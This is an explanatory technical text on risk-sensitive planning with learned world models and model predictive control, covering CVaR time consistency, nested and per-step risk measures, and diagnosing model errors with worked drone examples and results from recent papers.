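In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) found that a convincing video from a world model is not evidence of a good prediction. In their tests, a model generates a video for each possible action, such as a push on a block, and the planner picks the action whose video ends closest to the goal. They measured regret, which is 0 for the best available action and averages 1 for a random one. On a simulated pushing task, a standard measure of video quality had almost no correlation with regret (−0.03) among decisions made with the same model.

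Their alternative is a certificate, which compares the planner with always taking some fixed action b:

certificate = predicted advantage over b − (model error × difference in support).

Support is how well the recorded data cover an action. If the planner always picks an action that appears in 0.5% of the recordings, that action gets a weight of 200, and the average error could be small even if the error for that action is very large. Like Bakshi and Bose's bound, the formula multiplies an error by a distance from familiar behaviour. Decisions that passed had an average regret of 0.06, against 0.38 for the rest. Only 22% passed, and only 4% did when the data rarely contained the necessary actions.

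The remedy, called CURE, depends on why the certificate fails. If the data contain a few examples of the necessary actions, CURE gives those examples more weight in training and spends more computation on rollouts. If there are almost none, it collects new ones. When 5% of the recordings departed from the usual action, scoring 128 candidates instead of 16 cut one reweighted model's regret from 0.39 to 0.18. When only 0.5% did, the standard model's regret stayed at about 0.75 however many candidates it scored. Adding 300 new clips of the missing actions to the 0.5% data reduced regret from 0.73 to 0.29, while adding 300 clips chosen where the model was most uncertain reduced it only to 0.38.

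Tail scoring gave little protection from these errors. Averaged over four sets of tasks, choosing the action with the best worst rollout gave a regret of 0.46 with the scarcest data, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary planner given the same new clips. It was also slightly worse than the ordinary planner when there was more data. A model that is wrong about an action can be wrong in every rollout, including the worst one. The ordinary planner already favoured actions that were common in the data, which gave it some protection. A lower bound computed from ten separately trained models did better, with a regret of 0.43, and CURE reached 0.39. Each decision in these tests was a single action, so they don't show how the certificate would work for long plans.

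### Telling the causes apart

An experimenter can find out what went wrong by rescoring the winning plan, changing one thing at a time. Suppose the search gave the plan a cost of 5.

1. Score it with new particles from the same model. If the cost rises, the first particles were lucky, and the planner needs more of them or shared random draws.
2. Score it with networks that took no part in the search. If the cost rises now, the plan exploited the errors of particular networks. Averaging over more networks should help, as should a penalty on their disagreement.
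3. Run it many times in the real system or a trusted simulator. If the average cost is well above what all the networks predicted, they share the error. The planner then needs data on the plans it favours, or a limit on how far it may depart from recorded behaviour.
4. If the average is as predicted but some runs end badly, the model was right and the danger is bad luck. This is the case for CVaR, entropic risk or a limit on failures.

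A model can be too optimistic about every plan, so the same checks on randomly drawn plans serve as a control. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), planners received about 2 points less reward than predicted, whichever search method they used. The paper attributes this to a value network that became optimistic during training, and found no evidence that its stronger search exploited the model more. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only a small gap between predicted and actual reward on a pendulum-like task, perhaps because its planner used a short horizon and replanned at every step.

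Average prediction error is a poor substitute for these checks. In one test in *Not All Errors Matter* (2026), noise in the single variable that indicated the active goal caused the agent to enter a hazard in 35 of 240 episodes, but the total error did not reveal the problem.

Replacing learned components with the true ones helps show which part is at fault. With a learned dynamics model and the true reward, Bakshi and Bose's planner still beat the cloned policy on the cheetah and the drawer, which indicates that the scorer was at fault. On the hopper, hard search did worse than the cloned policy even with the true reward and the true simulator. Bakshi and Bose attribute this to falls after the planner's 20-step horizon, which no correction to the scorer would prevent. The search can also be too weak. Chang and colleagues give an example with ten possible actions, only one of which is right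 at each step. A random search over 1,000 plans finds the right three-step plan 63% of the time and the right ten-step plan about once in ten million searches.

A planner that faces both dangers can protect against them separately by computing a tail score within each network and then combining the scores. For Plan B at q = 0.1, if all five networks predict the true odds, each gives a score of 52.5. If instead four networks predict a certain cost of 5 and the fifth predicts a certain crash, the scores are 5, 5, 5, 5 and 100. The designer can average them to get 24 or take the highest, depending on how likely the fifth network is to be right.

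## How risk behaves when the plan is remade at every step

An MPC controller executes only the first action of each plan it chooses, so a run of 1,000 steps consists of the first actions of 1,000 different plans. The risk score of one plan can therefore differ greatly from the risk of the run. It can be too high because it doesn't account for the corrections the controller will make later, or too low because the run continues long after the plan's horizon.

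### Plans that cannot react

Suppose x is a drone's sideways distance from its path, and each step changes it to

x' = x + u + w,

where u is the controller's correction and w is a gust with mean zero and variance σ². A fixed plan sets every u in advance, so the gusts accumulate, and after H steps x has a variance of Hσ². If the drone instead cancels each error at the next step, with u = −x, only the latest gust is left and the variance stays at σ². Even cancelling half of the error each time keeps it below 4σ²/3.

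Suppose gusts push a drone off course at each step with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, and its path runs 1 metre from a wall. Under a fixed plan, the predicted position after 25 steps has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. That gives a 2.3% chance of being beyond the wall, so a planner with a 1% limit rejects the plan. If the drone fully corrects for each gust at the next step, the standard deviation stays at 0.1 metres and the wall is ten standard deviations away. The real drone replans at every step, so its flight will be much closer to the prediction with corrections.

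PETS gives every particle the same planned actions, so its predictions leave out the corrections the controller would make when it replans. This distorts tail scores more than averages, because the worst rollouts are often the ones that drifted furthest, and the controller would have corrected those most. A fixed plan also has to suit every possible parcel weight until the end of the horizon, although the true weight would soon become clear in a real drone flight. The survey *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that planning a single fixed sequence of actions can quickly make predictions unrealistically conservative.

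The remedy is to plan the corrections as well as the actions. *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression* (2017) uses the rule

action = planned action + K × (predicted mean state − actual state),

where the designer fixes the gain K beforehand and the planner chooses only the planned actions. A particle-based planner could apply the same rule to each particle with little extra computation.

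The planner can also choose the strength of the corrections. Optimising K directly is a hard, nonconvex problem even for linear systems. The problem becomes convex, though larger, if each action is instead a linear function of past disturbances. *Stochastic MPC with Online-optimized Policies and Closed-loop Guarantees* (2025) optimises feedback online for linear systems with Gaussian noise. The method's limits on failure probability hold for the system as it runs with replanning.

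Sasfi and colleagues point out that feedback makes the outputs less variable but the control inputs more variable, so their planner needs chance constraints on the inputs too. For example, a drone whose motors are already near full power can't cancel a strong gust.

When the goal is to minimize expected cost, planning how later actions will respond to what happens may add little. *On the Feedback Law in Stochastic Optimal Nonlinear Control* (2020) proves that making a new deterministic plan at every step is nearly optimal when the noise is small. The error shrinks with the fourth power of the noise, so halving the noise cuts the error to about a sixteenth. But this result concerns expected cost, and a planner with a chance constraint can still reject a good route because its plans leave out those later responses.

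### Preferences that reverse after the first step

Replanning can also change which plan looks safest. Suppose a drone has a 90% chance of calm air, which gives a total cost of 5. Otherwise it meets a headwind and has to choose between a detour and a shortcut. The detour brings the total cost to 20. The shortcut brings it to 10 with probability 0.9 and to 60 with probability 0.1. The planner minimises CVaR at q = 0.1.

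| When the planner scores the options | Detour | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Before take-off | 20 | 15 |
| After meeting the headwind | 20 | 60 |

Before take-off, the worst tenth of flights are the ones with a headwind. Taking the shortcut on those flights costs 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 60 = 15 on average, so the planner intends to take it. Once the headwind arrives, the worst tenth of what can still happen is the outcome that costs 60, and the planner takes the detour instead.

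The resulting behaviour has a CVaR of 20 and a mean cost of 6.5, both calculated at take-off. Sticking to the shortcut would have given a CVaR of 15 and a mean cost of 6.0, so the reversal makes both worse. If a van could have delivered the parcel at a guaranteed cost of 18, the planner would have rejected it in favour of the flight, because it scored the flight's CVaR at 15 when the true value was 20.

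In *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, Gagne and Dayan (2021) use a similar tree, with rewards instead of costs, to study planning by people and animals. They use the term "fixed CVaR" for planning in which the agent applies the same q at every stage. A controller that recomputes the CVaR of its plans at every step also uses the same q at every stage.

Fixed CVaR lacks time consistency. *A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control* (Singh, Chow and colleagues, 2017) describes this property informally as the requirement that if one option is less risky than another in every situation that could arise at the next step, it should also be less risky now. In the example, the detour is less risky after a headwind and makes no difference in calm air, yet it has the worse score before take-off.

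Expected cost and entropic risk with a constant θ are both time-consistent, because applying either measure step by step gives the same value as applying it to the total cost.

### Nested risk

One way to make CVaR time-consistent is to work backwards through the decisions:

score = c(0) + ρ(c(1) + ρ(c(2) + …)),

where c(t) is the cost of step t and ρ is a risk measure for a single step, such as CVaR. In the drone example, the planner first scores the choice in the headwind and finds that it would take the detour, at 20. Before take-off it therefore sees a 90% chance of 5 and a 10% chance of 20, which has a CVaR of 20 at q = 0.1. It sends the van.

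This planner never reverses its choice, but it incurs 18 on every delivery, whereas a drone committed to the shortcut would have averaged 6. Singh and colleagues cite Andrzej Ruszczyński's theorem that, under weak assumptions, every time-consistent risk measure has this nested form.

The time consistency in Liu and Belta's (2025) framework comes from nesting. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safe Control of Nonlinear Systems* states that the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula for CVaR ensures it, but the formula alone gives the same scores as in the table above and so produces the same reversal.

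Nesting can make caution build up from step to step. Rigter gives an example with two random steps and four equally likely outcomes, the worst two of which cost 2 and 4. At q = 0.5, the CVaR of the total cost is 3. The nested score is 4 because it counts only the worse half at both steps, a combination that occurs only a quarter of the time. In one of Gagne and Dayan's examples, a nested planner with q = 0.1 accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid an extremely remote chance of losing 5.

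But a nested score isn't always stricter. Suppose each of ten steps has a 1% chance of a crash that costs 100 and ends the flight, and there are no other costs. The flight crashes with a probability of 9.6%, so the CVaR of the total cost at q = 0.1 is about 96. The nested version raises the crash probability of each step from 1% to at most 10%, which gives a score of about 65. A designer who switches to nested CVaR and keeps the same q may therefore get a less cautious planner when the risk comes from a small chance of a crash at each of many steps.

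### A time-consistent controller

Singh and colleagues built an MPC controller around nested risk. It applies to linear systems in which a random disturbance changes how the system responds at each step. The disturbance must be drawn independently at each step from a finite list with known probabilities. The cost is quadratic, and the state and the controls have hard limits.

The controller plans a separate action for every sequence of disturbances that could occur within the horizon, so its predictions include feedback. It comes with two guarantees:

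- If the planning problem has a solution at the first step, it has one at every later step, whatever disturbances occur.
- The nested risk of the squared distance from the target shrinks exponentially.

The stability guarantee is stricter than stability on average. Suppose that at each step the squared distance halves with probability 0.2 and grows by 10% with probability 0.8. Its average shrinks by 2% per step. At q = 0.5, however, the worst half of the outcomes contains only growth, so the nested CVaR rises by 10% per step.

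In a simulation with a four-step horizon, lowering q reduced the cost that only 1% of runs exceeded but raised the mean cost.

The main obstacle is computing time, because the number of disturbance sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. Singh and colleagues timed a system with five state variables, two controls and six possible disturbances on a laptop:

| Horizon (steps) | Actions to plan | Mean time per decision |
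|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 0.02 s |
| 3 | 43 | 0.15 s |
| 4 | 259 | 1.84 s |
| 5 | 1,555 | 54.7 s |

They see the method as suited to systems that switch between modes over longer periods rather than to fast machines. They also concede that the controller may not be time-consistent over a whole run. Each planning problem is consistent on its own, but the horizon moves forward at every step, so each new problem includes costs that the previous one did not.

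### Keeping to the standard set at the start

The other way to avoid reversals is to keep judging the run from its beginning, which Gagne and Dayan call precommitted CVaR. The planner then has to change q as events unfold. The headwind flights are already the worst tenth, so after a headwind q rises from 0.1 to 1. The planner is then risk-neutral, so it minimises the average cost and takes the shortcut. This looks odd just after bad luck, but it fits the original aim of lowering the average cost of the worst tenth of flights.

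A planner can also do this by storing the cost so far and the threshold t from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. In the drone example, t is 5. After a headwind, the planner minimises the average amount by which the total cost will exceed 5, which is 10 for the shortcut and 15 for the detour. This works for a delivery, which has a definite start and end, but is harder to apply to a drone that patrols indefinitely.

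In *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021) search for a policy with the best CVaR of total reward when the model is uncertain. Their planner starts with a probability for each possible model and updates these probabilities after every observed transition. The policy can therefore account for what the planner will learn, which a fixed plan cannot do.

The search treats the problem as a game against an adversary that can make unfavourable models more likely (epistemic uncertainty) or make unfavourable events within each model more likely (aleatoric uncertainty). Along any trajectory, the factors by which it changes these probabilities can multiply to at most 1/q. At q = 0.1, an adversary that makes a bad model five times as likely can then only double the probability of a bad gust.

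The algorithm is a Monte Carlo tree search that alternates between the planner's choices, the adversary's choices and random events. The adversary has infinitely many options, so the search adds them gradually, using a Gaussian process to pick promising ones. The planner runs 100,000 simulations before its first action and 25,000 before each later one.

Rigter and colleagues tested it on two small problems, with 2,000 episodes per setting. In the betting game, the agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet in each of six rounds, with an unknown chance of winning. In the driving task, a car crosses a town with unknown traffic. The table gives rewards, so higher numbers are better.

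| Task | Planner | Mean of worst 3% | Mean of worst 20% | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting | CVaR, q = 0.03 | 9.98 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Betting | CVaR, q = 0.2 | 0.00 | 20.09 | 46.84 |
| Betting | Average reward | 0.00 | 17.07 | 59.36 |
| Driving | CVaR, q = 0.03 | 23.51 | 25.41 | 29.56 |
| Driving | CVaR, q = 0.2 | 18.91 | 27.76 | 38.33 |
| Driving | Average reward | 5.56 | 21.46 | 50.16 |

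Risk-averse planning improved the part of the outcome distribution it was meant to improve, but it substantially lowered the mean. At q = 0.03, the agent in the betting game hardly bet at all.

Another baseline also minimised tail risk, but planned with the average chance of winning instead of a range of possible chances. Even with q = 0.03, it lost everything in the worst 3% of episodes. The average chance of winning was 10/11, so six losses in a row had a predicted probability of about one in 1.8 million. Under the full range of possible chances, the probability is about one in 54, because a game with poor odds in the first round has the same odds in every round. In PETS, TS∞ preserves this persistence, unlike TS1.

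The search needed about 256 seconds of computation per driving episode at q = 0.03, compared with 74 seconds for the planner that maximised average reward. It also has to update its beliefs at every node of the tree, which rules out complicated sets of models.

The method also has a theoretical problem. It extends a way of splitting CVaR into stages, and this split can fail when the planner uses it to choose actions. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) prove this in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*. Many researchers had believed the split to be exact. Under the true CVaR, the adversary sees the whole policy before it uses its budget, whereas the staged version lets the planner choose later actions after seeing how the adversary has used it. This information can make the computed score better than any real policy can achieve.

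The rewards in the table come from actual episodes, so they remain valid, but the search will not necessarily reach the best CVaR, even with more computation. Hau and colleagues note that methods that track the accumulated reward, like the threshold method above, do not have this flaw.

### Small risks add up

A risk limit that looks strict at each step can still allow a high risk over a long run. If each of 100 steps has an independent 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep the risk over the whole run below 1%, the limit for each step would have to be about 0.01%. *Output Feedback Stochastic MPC with Hard Input Constraints* (2023) applies the same arithmetic to the risk that the planning problem becomes unsolvable. If that risk is p at each step, a task of T steps succeeds with probability (1 − p)^(T−1).

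When the risk limit covers a whole plan, adding up the risks of successive plans counts the same danger repeatedly, because the plans overlap. Suppose each 20-step plan has a 1% chance of failure, spread evenly over its steps. In a run of 2,000 steps, the controller makes 2,000 plans, but the run is only as long as 100 plans placed end to end, so its chance of failure is about 63%. If the danger always lies near the end of the plan, the controller may steer away before reaching it, which would make the run safer than this calculation suggests.

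The total risk also depends on whether crashes at different steps would share a cause. If the 1% is the chance that the model has the drone's weight wrong, and only that error can cause a crash, the total risk stays near 1% however long the flight lasts.

In *Closed-loop analysis of linear stochastic MPC with risk-averse constraints* (2026), the controller replans by minimising the cost from the latest measurement, but it checks the limits along a prediction that new measurements do not reset. The limits therefore keep the meaning they had at the start of the run.

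### CVaR of each immediate cost

Pariente and Indelman (September 2026) proposed a much simpler way to combine CVaR with planning over many steps in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*. Their method is meant for systems that cannot observe their own state exactly, such as a robot unsure of its position. The robot represents its belief about the state with weighted particles. At each step, the planner takes the CVaR of the immediate cost over these particles, where an ordinary planner would take the average. It then adds up these values across steps and averages over possible futures as usual.

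For example, if 5% of the particles are in a danger zone with a cost of 100 and the rest have zero cost, the average cost is 5 and the CVaR at q = 0.1 is 50. The objective is still the expected total cost, so existing planners need only a change in the cost calculation.

Per-step CVaR also has better error bounds than nested CVaR. In a nested score, each step can multiply the estimation error by 1/q, so at q = 0.1 the error can grow by a factor of 100,000 over five steps. With per-step CVaR, the error from sampling future beliefs doesn't depend on q. The factor 1/q appears only once, in the error from representing a belief with a limited number of particles.

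These bounds are still too loose to be much use in practice. For a ten-step horizon, 95% confidence and 1,000 sampled successors per belief, the sampling bound is about ten times the range of one step's cost. That is as wide as the whole range of the future cost, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. The bound on the particle error requires far more than the 200 particles the experiments used.

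Pariente and Indelman tested the method in four simulated tasks with q = 0.1 and 500 episodes per setting. The table gives the mean number of dangerous encounters per episode with POMCPOW, one of their two search algorithms.

| Task | Average cost | Nested CVaR | Per-step CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation among obstacles | 2.28 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Pushing an object | 2.79 | 2.18 | 1.66 |
| Chasing a target | 4.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
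| Pac-Man | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

With the other algorithm, PFT-DPW, per-step CVaR had the fewest dangerous encounters in all four tasks. In the chasing task, the danger zones gave a reward of 10 with probability 0.9 and −90 otherwise. The average is zero, so a risk-neutral planner did not penalize plans that entered them.

In the pushing task, the route to the goal passed close to an obstacle, and the caution of per-step CVaR lowered the success rate with POMCPOW from 64% to 33%. With nested CVaR, the planner reached the goal in 71% of episodes, though with more collisions.

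The paper states that per-step CVaR also gave the best CVaR of total reward in every task, but its figures don't fully support this. With POMCPOW, nested CVaR did better in three of the four tasks, although the difference in the chasing task was tiny.

Pariente and Indelman acknowledge that per-step CVaR may underestimate the risk of a whole trajectory when costs are strongly correlated over time. Suppose a drone has a 10% chance of a faulty motor, which adds a cost of 10 at each of ten steps. If the drone never learns whether the motor is faulty, the CVaR at q = 0.1 is 10 at every step, and these values sum to 100, which equals the CVaR of the total cost.

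But if a sensor reveals the fault just after take-off, before the costs arise, the drone knows its state at every later step. Each per-step CVaR then equals the ordinary cost, so the plan's score is its average cost of 10, while the CVaR of the total cost is still 100. If the same costs came from independent, visible gusts, each with a 10% chance of adding 10, the per-step score would again be 10, but the CVaR of the total would be only about 28. Per-step CVaR protects against danger the robot cannot see when it acts, and it gives these two flights the same score even though the total cost has a far worse tail in the flight with the possible fault.
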